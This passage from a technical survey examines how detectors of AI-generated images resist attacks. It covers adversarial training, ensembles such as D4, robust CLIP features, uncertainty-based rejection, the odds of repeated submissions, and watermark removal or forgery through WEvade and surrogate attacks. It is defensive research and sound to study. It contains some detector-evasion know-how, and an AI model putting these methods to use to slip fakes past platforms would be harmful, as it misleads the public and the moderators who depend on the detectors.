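The best OMAT detector, which used CLIP with low-rank adaptation, averaged 94.6% accuracy on GenImage's eight generators, up from 79.2% for the original CLIP detector. On BigGAN, which it was not trained on, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 97.3%. The benefit depended heavily on the network. A ResNet-50 gained only four points on average, and its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator it was trained on, fell from 99.3% to 84.1%. Even the best detector identified only 34% of the fakes in Chameleon, a collection of images that people had mistaken for photographs.

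Zhou and colleagues also trained the same CLIP network on images altered by three pixel attacks. Average accuracy on GenImage was between 81.8% and 83.5%, depending on the attack and its budget, at least 11 points below OMAT. Pixel training didn't collapse here, probably because they made the altered images once and reused them, so the detector never trained on attacks made against its updated weights. The tests used ordinary images from the eight generators, so they show that training on OMAT's images improved detection of unfamiliar generators more than pixel training did, but not that it made the detector harder to attack.

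A separate test of resistance repeated the starting-noise attack on three detectors, using 100 prompts. The attack succeeded 75% of the time against the original CLIP detector and 57% after OMAT retrained only its final layer. Against the version with low-rank adaptation, it succeeded 25% of the time, and the average number of steps rose from 44 to 161.

That is a real improvement against the attack used in training. But an attacker who fails can draw new starting noise and try again. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, an attacker would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Some prompts are probably harder than others, so the true figure could be lower. The test also doesn't show how well OMAT detectors would cope with pixel changes.

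### PROBE: adapting the generator, then the detector

Cao and colleagues retrain the generator, Stable Diffusion, instead of searching for starting noise. Their method, PROBE, uses the retrained generator to make images that the detector labels as real, then trains the detector on these along with photographs and ordinary generated images.

In tests of PROBE on seven image collections, including images gathered from social media, ResNet-50's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on real and on generated images) rose from 63.5% to 78.1%. The balanced accuracy of a stronger detector built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, rose from 87.4% to 93.9%.

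ResNet-50's gains varied widely between generators. In one collection, its balanced accuracy rose from 54.5% to 90.2% on DALL·E 3 and from 59.7% to 93.0% on SDXL, but stayed below 50% on DALL·E 2 and Adobe's Firefly. The DINOv2 detector generalised better and gained 10 points on average across six GANs and an autoregressive generator.

To check whether ResNet-50 had improved only because it had more training images, Cao and colleagues compared PROBE with three other ways of adding fakes. The table gives average balanced accuracy on five of the collections.

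| Extra fakes in training | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9 |
| Ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.5 |
| The same images, altered with PGD on their pixels | 70.6 |
| Images made with PGD on the latents during generation | 70.2 |
| PROBE | 76.0 |

More than a third of PROBE's gain could therefore come from extra data alone. The pixel and latent attacks were about equally useful for training, whereas Zhou and colleagues found generator-side images far more useful. The two studies used different detectors and different latent attacks, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

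The first round added 14.6 points, but repeating the whole process added only 1.3 in a second round and 0.7 in a third. Cao and colleagues conclude that later rounds mostly produce the same kinds of image. The generator also made similar images against different detectors, and combining images made against three detectors raised the average by only 0.7 points. Using three generators raised it by 2.1 points with the same number of images.

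These figures measure accuracy on images from other generators, not resistance to attack. The DINOv2 detector also stayed above 90% after strong blurring, compression or shrinking, but none of those changes was designed to fool it. Later rounds of training brought only small gains, but the generator may still have fooled the updated detector easily, with images that didn't help it detect those from other generators.

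### What the PolyJuice images changed

Dehdashtian and colleagues report that tuning detectors on images from PolyJuice, their method for steering latents, cut the share of fakes that the detectors missed by up to 30 percentage points. They changed only the detection threshold, choosing the value that best separated photographs from a mix of ordinary fakes and PolyJuice images that had fooled the detectors. Adversarial training usually updates a detector's weights, which they left unchanged.

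The largest improvement was for RINE on small FLUX-dev images, where the share of missed fakes fell from 52.0% to 21.8%. UnivCLIP's share fell from 69.2% to 47.0%. These images were unsteered, so the test doesn't show whether the new threshold would stop PolyJuice.

The steered images also probably don't account for all of the improvement. In a separate experiment, Dehdashtian and colleagues reset the thresholds using only photographs and ordinary FLUX-dev images. RINE then missed 21.8% of unsteered fakes, the same as when PolyJuice's steered images were included, and UnivCLIP missed 33.7%, fewer than when they were included. The steered images did seem to help with Stable Diffusion 3.5, where RINE missed 3.8% of fakes instead of 8.0%. But a lower threshold always catches more fakes, and without the corresponding false-alarm rates we can't tell how many more photographs the detectors would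 flag.

A new threshold doesn't change how the detector ranks images, so steering can still work against it, as it did after the recalibration with ordinary images. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest instead training the detector so that the images it misses no longer differ systematically from those it catches, which would leave PolyJuice no direction in which to steer the generator. They don't test this defence.

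### When the attacker retrains as well

An attacker can respond to adversarial training by changing the attack. Abdullah and colleagues tested one such response with their StyleCLIP attack, which uses a surrogate detector to guide the retraining of the generator.

The three detectors that had held up best against the original attack, Gram-Net, UnivCLIP and Patch-Forensics, were each trained on a balanced set of 5,000 photographs and adversarial fakes. The attacker's surrogate model was then trained on the same fakes but different photographs, and it guided the generator in making 1,000 new images.

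| Detector | Relative loss of recall before adversarial training (%) | Relative loss after both sides retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gram-Net | 47.20 | 3.43 |
| UnivCLIP | 12.47 | 1.12 |
| Patch-Forensics | 40.96 | 15.57 |

These results are the strongest generator-side evidence of resistance because the attacker adapted too and the test measured recall on newly attacked images. Patch-Forensics still lost more than four times as much recall as Gram-Net, although their losses had been similar at the start.

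Abdullah and colleagues warn against treating adversarial training as a robust defence. The detectors still lose some recall, and an attacker might adapt in a way that changes the images much more. Their own attacker kept the same generator, kind of surrogate and objective. The defenders had also trained their detectors on images from that generator, so the new images probably resembled those the detectors had already seen.

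The attacker's adaptation may have weakened the attack, because a surrogate trained to recognise adversarial fakes is harder to fool. The original attack updated the generator only 50 times per image. If the second attack kept that limit, some of its images may not have fooled even the surrogate. An attacker with more time could keep updating the generator until they did, or query the target detector.

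### Does resistance carry over between pixel and generator attacks?

None of these experiments shows that resistance to pixel changes protects a detector against manipulation of the generator, or the reverse. When researchers attacked an adversarially trained detector again, they used the same kind of attack as in training. The closest evidence is Cao and colleagues' comparison, in which training on fakes with altered pixels helped ResNet-50 recognise images from new generators, but those images had not been attacked.

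Training a detector on images with altered pixels probably gives little protection against images made by steering the generator, and the reverse is probably also true. Steering the generator or changing its starting noise can change pixels by several times a budget of 8/255, which takes the image outside the region that pixel training covers.

A detector trained on generator outputs might even become easier to fool with pixel changes. Zhou and colleagues want OMAT to make detectors more sensitive to the traces that every image from a generator shares. If those traces are faint, a pixel attack can disturb them with small changes, and a detector that relies on them more would be more affected. But a detector that learns several kinds of trace might be harder to fool, because the attacker would have to disturb all of them.

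Two experiments would settle much of this: running PGD with full access against detectors trained with OMAT or PROBE, and steering a face generator against Sun and colleagues' pixel-trained network. A defender could also train on both kinds of image by making $S(x)$ the union of the two sets. The detector would then have to withstand whichever attack was worse for it, but including the pixel-altered images could bring back the collapse Zhang and colleagues observed.

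## Do ensembles and stronger image features resist attack?

An ensemble combines the results of several detectors, so that an attack on one may leave the others working. A defender can also build a single detector on image features that are harder to disturb. Both approaches have weakened particular attacks, but most of the tests used attackers who didn't know about the defence. In the few tests where they did know, the defence lost some or all of its benefit.

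### What combining detectors gains

Suppose two detectors each have 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent. If a platform flags an image whenever either detector does, a fake passes only when both miss it:

$$\text{recall} = 1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%.$$

On a platform with a million images, 1% of them synthetic, the pair catches 9,600 fakes, compared with 8,000 for one detector, but it also flags 96,525 real images instead of 49,500. A majority vote among three such detectors improves on a single detector in both respects, with 89.6% recall and a 0.7% false alarm rate.

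These gains depend on the detectors making independent mistakes, and an attacker can remove that independence. Suppose an attack cuts each detector's recall to 10%. If their mistakes were still independent, the pair would catch 19% of the fakes. If the same altered images fool both, the pair catches 10%, the same as either detector alone, but still raises nearly twice as many false alarms. The majority vote is more fragile, because an attack that fully defeats two of the three detectors stops the ensemble from flagging any fakes, even if the third detector catches them all. Attackers can try to fool several detectors at once by optimising one perturbation against all of them, as Eddoubi and colleagues did for RAID.

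Abdullah and colleagues combined the frequency method with UnivCLIP, the detector built on CLIP features, and flagged an image if either detector did. On images from their 16 customised versions of Stable Diffusion, average recall rose from 71.3% for the frequency method alone to 90.0%, and F1 from 77.27% to 86.25%. Pairing the frequency method with Gram-Net, a convolutional texture detector, gave almost the same F1 (86.21%), so the benefit didn't depend on CLIP. If the test sets held equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the published figures imply that adding UnivCLIP raised the false-alarm rate from about 13% to about 18%.

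Nobody tried to evade detection in that test, so it shows that the pair works better on unfamiliar generators, not that it resists attack. Abdullah and colleagues' StyleCLIP attack, which retrains a face generator against a surrogate detector, gives some idea of how well the pair would resist. After the strongest version of that attack, the frequency method caught 11.6% of the faces and UnivCLIP caught 80.7%. The pair would therefore have caught between 80.7% and 92.3%, depending on how many faces both methods caught, and nearly all of those detections would have come from UnivCLIP.

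### Giving each detector different evidence

Detectors with different architectures can still learn the same fragile traces, and then one perturbation fools them all. In *D4*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this by giving each member of an ensemble a separate part of the image's frequency spectrum.

The design relies on the traces of generation being spread across the spectrum. Hooda and colleagues found that a simple convolutional classifier still detected fakes well with a random 6% of the frequencies, whereas a small random subset of the pixels was not enough. They built D4 in three steps:

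1. Attack a detector and measure how much each frequency contributes to fooling it.
2. Rank the frequencies by that measure and deal them out in turn to four networks, so that no network gets most of the fragile ones.
3. Train each network adversarially on its own share of the spectrum, with all other frequencies set to zero, and combine the four verdicts by a vote.

They also worked out why this should help. Let $g$ be the gradient of one network's error and $\gamma$ the increase in error that makes it accept a fake. To a first approximation, a perturbation $r$ of length $\epsilon$ fools the network if $r \cdot g \ge \gamma$. The number of mutually perpendicular perturbations that can do this is at most

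$$k = \frac{\epsilon^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

Networks that use separate frequencies have perpendicular gradients, so progress against one network is no help against another. If $n$ such networks are equally sensitive and a perturbation has to fool all of them, the limit falls to

$$k = \frac{\epsilon^2\|g\|^2}{n\gamma^2}.$$

With four networks, a quarter as many directions work, which makes it harder for a query attack to find one by trial and error. An attacker with gradients needs only one direction. With $k = 1$, the smallest successful change grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so it only doubles for four networks. By this estimate, D4 should hinder query attacks much more than white-box attacks.

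Hooda and colleagues tested D4 with six query attacks on 100 synthetic bedroom images. Each attack was limited to 50,000 queries per image and an $L_2$ change of 10. The team estimates that 50,000 queries would cost $50 to $75 on a commercial service. An $L_2$ change of 10, spread evenly over the image, shifts each colour value by about 6.6 grey levels. The table gives the percentage of fakes that each attack got past the detector. Average precision is the measure for unattacked images, and it is 100% when every fake scores higher than every real image.

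| Detector | Average precision, no attack | SurFree attack | QEBA attack | Range for the other four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet, three architectures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77–100 |
| ARDD, three architectures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90–100 |
| ARDD-AT, three architectures, adversarially trained | 100 | 91 | 97 | 18–43 |
| One adversarially trained network, full spectrum | 98 | 93 | 53 | 6–51 |
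| D4, four networks | 93 | 28 | 2 | 0–8 |

The two ordinary ensembles offered almost no protection, although each combined three quite different networks. Hooda and colleagues trained D4 and the single full-spectrum network with the same procedure, so comparing them isolates the effect of splitting the frequencies. Splitting cut SurFree's success rate from 93% to 28%, but it also lowered average precision by five points. The 28% comes from 100 images, so its margin of error is about nine points either way.

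D4 resisted attacks even better on images from two other diffusion models, where the best attack succeeded 15% of the time for one and never for the other. It also kept much of its resistance when tested on faces instead of bedrooms, although its training data included no faces. Its average precision did fall to 78% on one generator's faces.

Adding a weaker detector to D4 improved detection of GAN images but also made attacks succeed more often. D4 had been trained only on diffusion images, and its average precision on ProGAN images was only 59%. Hooda and colleagues added Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues' convolutional detector and flagged an image if either detector did. Average precision rose to 100%, but SurFree's success rate rose from 28% against D4 alone to 63% against the combination. The likely reason is that many ProGAN images were caught only by the added detector, so SurFree had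 to fool only that detector, which it always did when the detector was used alone.

These results cover attackers who send queries and change pixels. Hooda and colleagues left white-box attacks to future work and didn't test transferred perturbations or images made by steering a generator. In a test they call adaptive, the attacker subtracts the average spectral difference between fakes and photographs to remove the telltale peaks. D4's average precision barely changed, at 92%. That attacker knew the detector used frequencies but didn't optimise against D4's four networks.

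### Ensembles against an attacker who knows them

Combined defences have a poor record against attacks designed to defeat them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three such defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, with full access to the networks and full knowledge of each defence. The networks recognised handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, and none was a detector of AI-generated images.

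One of the defences, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on an image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. If the three outputs differ too much, it rejects the image as attacked. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. Its inventors reported 99.74% accuracy at detecting attacks made without knowledge of the defence.

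He and colleagues searched for perturbations that also worked on the altered copies. They succeeded with every object photograph they tried. The average $L_2$ change was 0.214 with no defence, 0.205 against smoothing and 0.945 against colour reduction, which was still too small to see. The full scheme was little harder to fool than colour reduction alone. They also combined three detectors of altered images that other researchers had designed separately, and evading all three took hardly more distortion than evading the strongest one. Images made to beat one defence often beat others too, which they suggest may explain why combining defences added so little.

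He and colleagues' result shows that a good score against an attacker unaware of the defence can be a poor guide to how it fares against one who knows about it. It doesn't show that D4 would fail, because none of their ensembles gave adversarially trained members separate inputs. The closest equivalent of their attack for D4 would follow the gradients of all four networks and stop when the vote changes.

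### Features trained to change little

A defender can also adversarially train the network that supplies a detector's features. RobustCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned so that its features change little when someone perturbs the pixels. Mavali and colleagues replaced ordinary CLIP with RobustCLIP in UnivCLIP and retrained only the final linear layer. This avoids adversarially training the detector itself, which had made some detectors no better than chance.

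Two versions of RobustCLIP were tested, one trained against perturbations of up to 2/255 and the other against perturbations of up to 4/255. Both were attacked with a larger budget of 8/255. The table gives the AUC.

| Attack | Ordinary CLIP | RobustCLIP, 2/255 | RobustCLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| PGD on three surrogates | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Three surrogates, with random resizing | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
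| One perturbation shared by all images | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Query attack, up to 500 queries | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

(For the attack with random resizing, Mavali and colleagues' text gives 0.69 and 0.76 instead of 0.61 and 0.72.)

This is a large improvement for a simple substitution, but the detector still misses most attacked fakes at a realistic threshold. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the more robust version caught 54% of fakes before any attack and 30% after the attack with random resizing. Ordinary UnivCLIP caught 66% before the attack and none after it.

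Mavali and colleagues also did not tailor their attacks to the defence. They reused the attacks from their tests of undefended detectors, and none of the three surrogates used RobustCLIP. Only the query attack used the target's own responses, and it was the weakest of their attacks on undefended detectors. An attacker who suspected that the target used RobustCLIP could build a surrogate on it too.

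An attack can be much more effective when the surrogate resembles the target detector. When Mavali and colleagues attacked ordinary UnivCLIP, PGD built on a convolutional surrogate lowered its AUC from 0.91 to 0.81, while PGD built on another CLIP-based detector lowered it to 0.18.

The same concern applies to a detector that Abdullah and colleagues built on OpenCLIP-ConvNeXt-Large, which was trained on two billion image–text pairs, five times as many as CLIP. The detector had 97.6% recall on unattacked faces. Their StyleCLIP attack reduced its recall by at most 0.41% in relative terms, compared with 12.47% for UnivCLIP.

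The attacker had no access to the detector and used the same three surrogates as before, all trained on less data. Abdullah and colleagues wanted to use the larger network as the surrogate but could not, because StyleCLIP and OpenCLIP needed incompatible versions of the PyTorch library. The omission matters because UnivCLIP had lost much more recall to the strongest surrogate than to the other two. Abdullah and colleagues raise the possibility of an arms race in which the advantage goes to whoever has the better pretrained network.

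The defender's advantage may come from training data rather than parameter count, since the new detector's network has 351 million parameters and the strongest surrogate's has 623 million. The networks also differ in design, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of design from that of data.

### Statistics that an existing attack left alone

Another way to choose features is to study an attack and find something it failed to disguise. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, did this with the StyleCLIP attack. They argue that the retrained generator imitates the average strength and spread of a photograph's frequencies but doesn't remove rare, extreme values, which come from the way a GAN enlarges its internal grid. Kurtosis measures how common such extremes are:

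$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(c-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $c$ is a frequency coefficient, $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The fourth power makes a few extreme coefficients count heavily.

Shahjahan and colleagues added kurtosis and three simpler statistics to five of the detectors that Abdullah and colleagues had tested. They retrained each detector on ordinary images, then ran it on the attack images that Abdullah's team had published. With the strongest surrogate, the relative loss of recall fell from 88.35% to 9.80% for the frequency method and from 70.85% to 15.03% for Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues' detector. Patch-Forensics improved less and still lost 58.60% of its recall.

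They also report raising the accuracy of the CLIP-based detector D³ from 81.9% to 97.15%. That comparison is less convincing because the original D³ was only 80.8% accurate on an unattacked set of StyleCLIP's images, so its errors had little to do with the attack. It had not trained on StyleCLIP's images, whereas the improved version had trained on unattacked images from that set. However, in a separate comparison of the added statistics, stopping at the second or third order gave about 79% accuracy, which suggests that kurtosis itself contributed.

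All of these attack images predate the defence. In a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues then acted as an attacker who knows the defence, optimising fakes to match the kurtosis of photographs across frequency bands. The improved frequency method lost about 30% of its recall, roughly three times its loss to the unaware attack. It still did much better than the original method had, but this was a first attempt at such an attack. On the RAID images, which are pixel attacks, the additions raised D³'s average precision only from 85.7% to 87.25%.

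Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, also look for evidence that an attack may leave behind. Their detector, DTS-Det, learns how fine textures in one part of an image relate to textures elsewhere, and a second stream checks for odd-looking content. They designed it to recognise both images generated from text and images made by editing an existing one.

The DTS-Det paper tests its detector against two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker passes a finished fake through a generator again, which keeps the content but can overwrite the original traces. DTS-Det still caught 95.2% of these fakes. In the second, the attacker uses several surrogate models to build a perturbation. DTS-Det caught 88.1% of these fakes overall and 81.6% at the largest perturbation. The introduction describes both attacks as adaptive, but the attackers couldn't query the detector or use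 its gradients, and the paper's threat model excludes white-box attacks and attacks optimised against DTS-Det.

### Detectors that watch for a reaction

Some detectors disturb an image slightly and measure what happens. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RA-Det*, found that the features a pretrained network extracts from a photograph stay fairly stable under a small disturbance, while the features of a generated image drift further. For a feature network $f$ and a small random disturbance $\delta$, they define the drift as

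$$\mathrm{Shift}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2\big].$$

Random noise shows the difference only weakly, so RA-Det trains a second network to choose a disturbance that makes it clearer. The detector then combines the resulting drift with the image's ordinary features and a map of its fine detail.

Trained on ProGAN images alone, RA-Det averaged 93.47% accuracy across 16 generators, compared with 85.66% for the next-best detector. Without the part that measures drift, its accuracy fell to 85.73%. Even without an attack, it performed poorly on some newer generators, scoring 57% on one set of FLUX images. Training on Stable Diffusion images instead raised that score to 85%.

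RA-Det's robustness tests covered JPEG compression and blur but not adversarial attacks, which the researchers leave to future work. There are reasons to think such attacks could succeed. The drift is a small difference between two nearly identical things, the same weakness Jiang and colleagues found in reconstruction errors. A white-box attacker could also compute gradients through both of RA-Det's networks and look for a change that reduces the drift.

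The theory behind RA-Det also leaves room for attack. Its developers prove, under assumptions about the feature network, that generated images drift further than photographs on average by at least a certain amount. This minimum gap grows as the generator reproduces its training images more closely. But the proof covers only the average, so a forger can generate many images and keep one that drifts little.

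### Refusing to judge uncertain images

A detector can also decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, built a system that scores each image's uncertainty as

$$u = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

and rejects the image if $u$ exceeds a threshold. The $x_j$ are six measures of uncertainty from three techniques. One technique runs the classifier 20 times with parts of it randomly switched off and checks how much the answers vary. Another measures how sensitive the classifier's parameters are to the image. The third uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an image becomes less like the training images. A search procedure chooses the weights $w_j$ and the threshold to keep as many correct verdicts, and reject as many wrong ones, as possible.

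The system rejected about 61% of the images altered with PGD or FGSM (the single-step gradient attack) that had fooled the classifier. The Gaussian process alone rejected up to 80%, but the combined score rejected fewer correct verdicts. At the 61% rejection rate, an attack that fools the classifier 90% of the time would still get about 35% of its fakes through.

In their usual form, PGD and FGSM try only to change the classifier's verdict and ignore any rejection rule. An attacker who knew the rule could lower the uncertainty score at the same time:

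$$\min_\delta\; f(x+\delta) + \lambda\, u(x+\delta).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's estimate that the image is fake, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacks on TRIM used the same idea.

The platform also has to decide what to do with rejected images. Yumlembam and colleagues suggest retraining the detector on the rejected fakes, and accept that the system will sometimes reject correct verdicts on images from newer generators. But someone has to label the rejected images first, and until then the platform must either publish them or hold them back.

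### Cleaning the image first

Purification is meant to remove a perturbation before detection, for example by denoising the image. Hooda and colleagues point to methods that take up to 30 minutes per image, which is far too long for a large platform, but they note that purification could be combined with a defence such as D4.

Besides being slow, cleaning can remove the faint traces that detectors use to recognise generated images, as JPEG compression did for some detectors in Awad and colleagues' tests. The defender could retrain the detector on cleaned images, but the detector would then have to rely on whatever coarser traces remained.

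Randomised smoothing has a similar drawback. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the detector's most common classification, so a small perturbation has less influence on the result. This helps only if the detector works well on noisy images, but mild noise alone reduced D4's average precision from 93% to 78%.

Neither method is designed for images that a generator made evasive from the start, because those images contain no separate perturbation to remove. For example, most of TIGA's steered faces still passed as real after moderate JPEG compression.

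## What can detection still promise against a persistent attacker?

A forger whose image is caught can submit another. If any convincing picture will do, and a detector with recall $r$ judges each one independently, the forger needs an average of $1/(1-r)$ submissions to get one through. The chance that at least one of $k$ submissions passes is $1-r^k$.

| Recall | Average submissions needed | Chance of success within 3 | Chance of success within 10 |
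|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 49% | 89% |
| 90% | 10 | 27% | 65% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% | 10% |

Carlini and Farid made this argument about fake profile pictures, using the 90% figure. The forger doesn't have to attack the detector. Carlini and Farid also say that ordinary edits (resizing, cropping or recompressing an image) often lower recall by more than ten percentage points, which would move the forger from the second row of the table to the first.

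In practice, the attempts are not fully independent. A detector might have 90% recall because it catches everything from nine generators and nothing from a tenth. It would then catch ten more images from any of the nine but miss the first image from the tenth. A forger can also test images on surrogate detectors and upload only the ones most likely to pass.

### What a limit on submissions changes

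Suppose a platform uses a detector with 90% recall and suspends any account after three flagged images in a row. A forger has a 27% chance of getting at least one image through before the suspension. With ten accounts, the forger has 30 attempts and a 96% chance, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the platform controls new accounts.

The limit also makes the detector's verdicts on accounts more reliable, because they are based on several images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag all of an honest user's first three photographs about once in 8,000 cases, compared with 73% of cases for the forger. This again assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. Someone whose camera or editing software regularly triggers the detector would be suspended far more often.

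Daily upload limits hamper query attacks much more than they hamper simple repeated uploads. Guo and colleagues found that the web pages of two commercial detectors accepted 100 images a day. At that rate, the 1,000 queries that TIGA uses to steer one face would take ten days, and the 10,000 that Guo and colleagues allowed one of their attacks would take 100 days. Ten ordinary uploads could be done in a morning. Both companies also sell API access, so the daily limit may not stop an attacker who pays.

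A forger who needs one particular image has a harder task. If the image is already in circulation or has to match others, the forger can't replace it with a new one and has to alter it, for example with pixel attacks like Carlini and Farid's, which are more complicated than uploading another picture. A fake of a known politician at a particular event is an intermediate case, because the forger can generate it again but has less freedom over what it shows.

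### Who moves first

Carlini and Farid argue that whichever side commits first is at a disadvantage. When a platform deploys a detector, the forger can study it and needs to find only one attack that works, while the platform has to prevent them all. But once the forger publishes an image, they can no longer change it, and the defender can test it with detectors developed later. A fact-checking organisation might do this with old news photographs.

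The forger therefore has the advantage over hours or days, and the defender has it over months or years. Carlini and Farid think this favours the forger online, because a tweet gets half of its attention within minutes. A later check can still correct the historical record or expose a network of fake accounts, but it can't stop a false picture from influencing an election the next day.

Carlini and Farid still consider imperfect detectors worthwhile because they make a convincing fake harder and slower to produce. A detector would have been an obstacle for the 17-year-old who invented Andrew Walz, though they admit that this is a low bar. They also warn that a detector people trust too much can be worse than none, since a fake that passes becomes more believable.

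### What happens as generated images approach photographs

The defender's long-term advantage depends on the image still containing a trace to find. Any detector divides all possible images into those it flags and those it doesn't, so its performance is limited by how much the two kinds of image overlap:

$$\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(R,F).$$

Here $R$ is the distribution of real images and $F$ is the distribution of generated ones. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $R$ and $F$ assign to the same set of images. If TV is 0.6, a detector that catches 90% of generated images must also flag at least 30% of real ones. Catching 95% raises that minimum to 35%.

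Generated images and photographs can look alike even when the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions is large. Suppose the first colour value were even in every generated image and odd in every photograph. Nobody could see the difference, yet a detector could separate the two groups perfectly until someone changed that value by one.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, therefore asked how well a detector can perform if it must also tolerate noise. They consider a detector that extracts features $\phi(x)$ from an image and gives the same verdict with probability at least $1-\alpha$ after random noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs those features. They measure the gap between real and generated images by the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest average distance one would have to move the features of one group to make them match the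 other. For Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ close to zero, their limit is approximately

$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \psi - \frac{\psi^2}{2}, \qquad \psi = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. If $W$ is twice the noise level, the AUC can be at most 0.95. If the two are equal, the maximum is 0.81, and if $W$ is a tenth of the noise level, it is 0.54, barely better than guessing. As generated images approach photographs, a defender has to give up either accuracy or tolerance to noise.

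The theorem doesn't establish how large $W$ is for today's generators or whether it will keep shrinking. $W$ also depends on the features, so a detector with better features may have a larger $W$. The theorem's noise is random and affects the features, whereas an attacker chooses changes to the pixels, so the theorem doesn't predict whether a particular attack will succeed. It also covers only one image at a time, and several images from the same account provide more evidence.

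Saberi and colleagues tested the trade-off on photographs and two sets of face swaps by training detectors to tolerate increasing amounts of noise in their features. The detectors' AUC fell as their tolerance rose. This supports the trade-off, but because the images stayed the same throughout, it doesn't show what happens as generators improve.

### Watermarks compared with passive detectors

A generator's operator can watermark its images so that detectors don't have to rely on traces the generator leaves by accident. Guo and colleagues call detectors that don't use a watermark "passive", and compared them with watermark-based detectors on the same images.

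The tests covered three ways of adding a watermark. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the generator's starting noise, and its detector runs the diffusion process backwards to recover the pattern. Stable Signature fine-tunes the generator so that every image contains the mark. StegaStamp uses one neural network to write a string of bits into a finished image and another to read it back. A variant, Smoothed StegaStamp, reads 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the median result.

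A bit string lets the operator choose the false-alarm rate in advance. Guo and colleagues used 32 random bits and a threshold of 81.25%, so an image has to match at least 27. If each bit of an unmarked image matches with probability one half, the chance of a false alarm is

$$\sum_{m=27}^{32}\binom{32}{m}2^{-32} \approx 0.00006.$$

Among 990,000 real images, that is about 56 false alarms, compared with 49,500 for a passive detector with a 5% false-alarm rate.

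On unaltered images, the watermark detectors were 99% to 100% accurate. The best passive detector, DE-FAKE, averaged 96.5%, although it had trained on images from the same sources as the test images. On the Stable Diffusion set, after JPEG compression at quality 40, DE-FAKE was 88% accurate and Smoothed StegaStamp was still 100% accurate. At quality 20, Smoothed StegaStamp was 99% accurate, but Tree-Ring was only 88% accurate and Stable Signature 72%.

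Smoothed StegaStamp also held up well against query attacks. Its main weakness was the white-box attack, which got every fake past every detector tested with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels if colour values run from 0 to 1). DE-FAKE failed completely at 0.003. Guo and colleagues left out Tree-Ring because it needed too much computation.

Smoothed StegaStamp takes 6.8 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for a large platform. Checking 3,000 images a second would take about 20 graphics processors like the one used in the test, with each processor handling one image at a time. DE-FAKE would need about 970 and Tree-Ring about 6,500.

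Four of the benchmark's seven authors also developed Smoothed StegaStamp, so independent tests would be useful. The comparison assumes that every generated image has a watermark, which favours watermark detectors over passive ones.

### How attackers remove or forge a watermark

*Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023) introduces WEvade, an attack on watermarks that store bits. The first version of the attack uses the gradients of the decoder, the network that reads the watermark, to flip every bit. The defender can catch this by also flagging images that match unusually few bits, since an ordinary photograph matches about half.

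The second version avoids that check by aiming for a random string $w_t$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{match}\big(\mathrm{Dec}(x+\delta),\,w_t\big) \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where Dec is the decoder, match is the share of bits that agree, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for error. A random string agrees with the true watermark on about half of its bits, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true one. For a 30-bit watermark, a threshold of 80% and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, their theorem implies that at least 99.8% of images pass once the search has succeeded, even if the defender checks for too few matches as well as too many. Ordinary edits that changed the images no more than WEvade did got none past. Training the watermark networks on attacked images forced WEvade to make larger changes, but these were still small.

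WEvade also has a query version that needs only the detector's labels. It starts with a copy of the image compressed heavily enough to pass the detector, then moves that copy back towards the original while checking that it still passes. The default limit was 2,000 queries per image.

Transfer attacks worked less well. Jiang, Zhang and Gong trained their own watermark networks as a surrogate, but the surrogate decoded different bits than the target did, so few attacks carried over to the target. Two watermark systems need not use the same code, whereas passive detectors often learn the same traces from similar images.

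Saberi and colleagues got around this by training a surrogate to detect the watermark without reading its bits. They used 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images and sent the real detector no queries. PGD on this surrogate reduced Tree-Ring's AUC to 0.14 with a budget of only 2/255. StegaStamp was much more robust. Its AUC was 1.00 at 4/255 and 0.92 at 8/255, and fell to chance only at 12/255, where the noise may be visible. Guo and colleagues didn't include this attack in their benchmark.

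Another of their attacks adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. If the watermark changes the image only slightly, enough noise makes marked and unmarked images overlap, and no denoiser can restore the difference. Saberi and colleagues proved that afterwards

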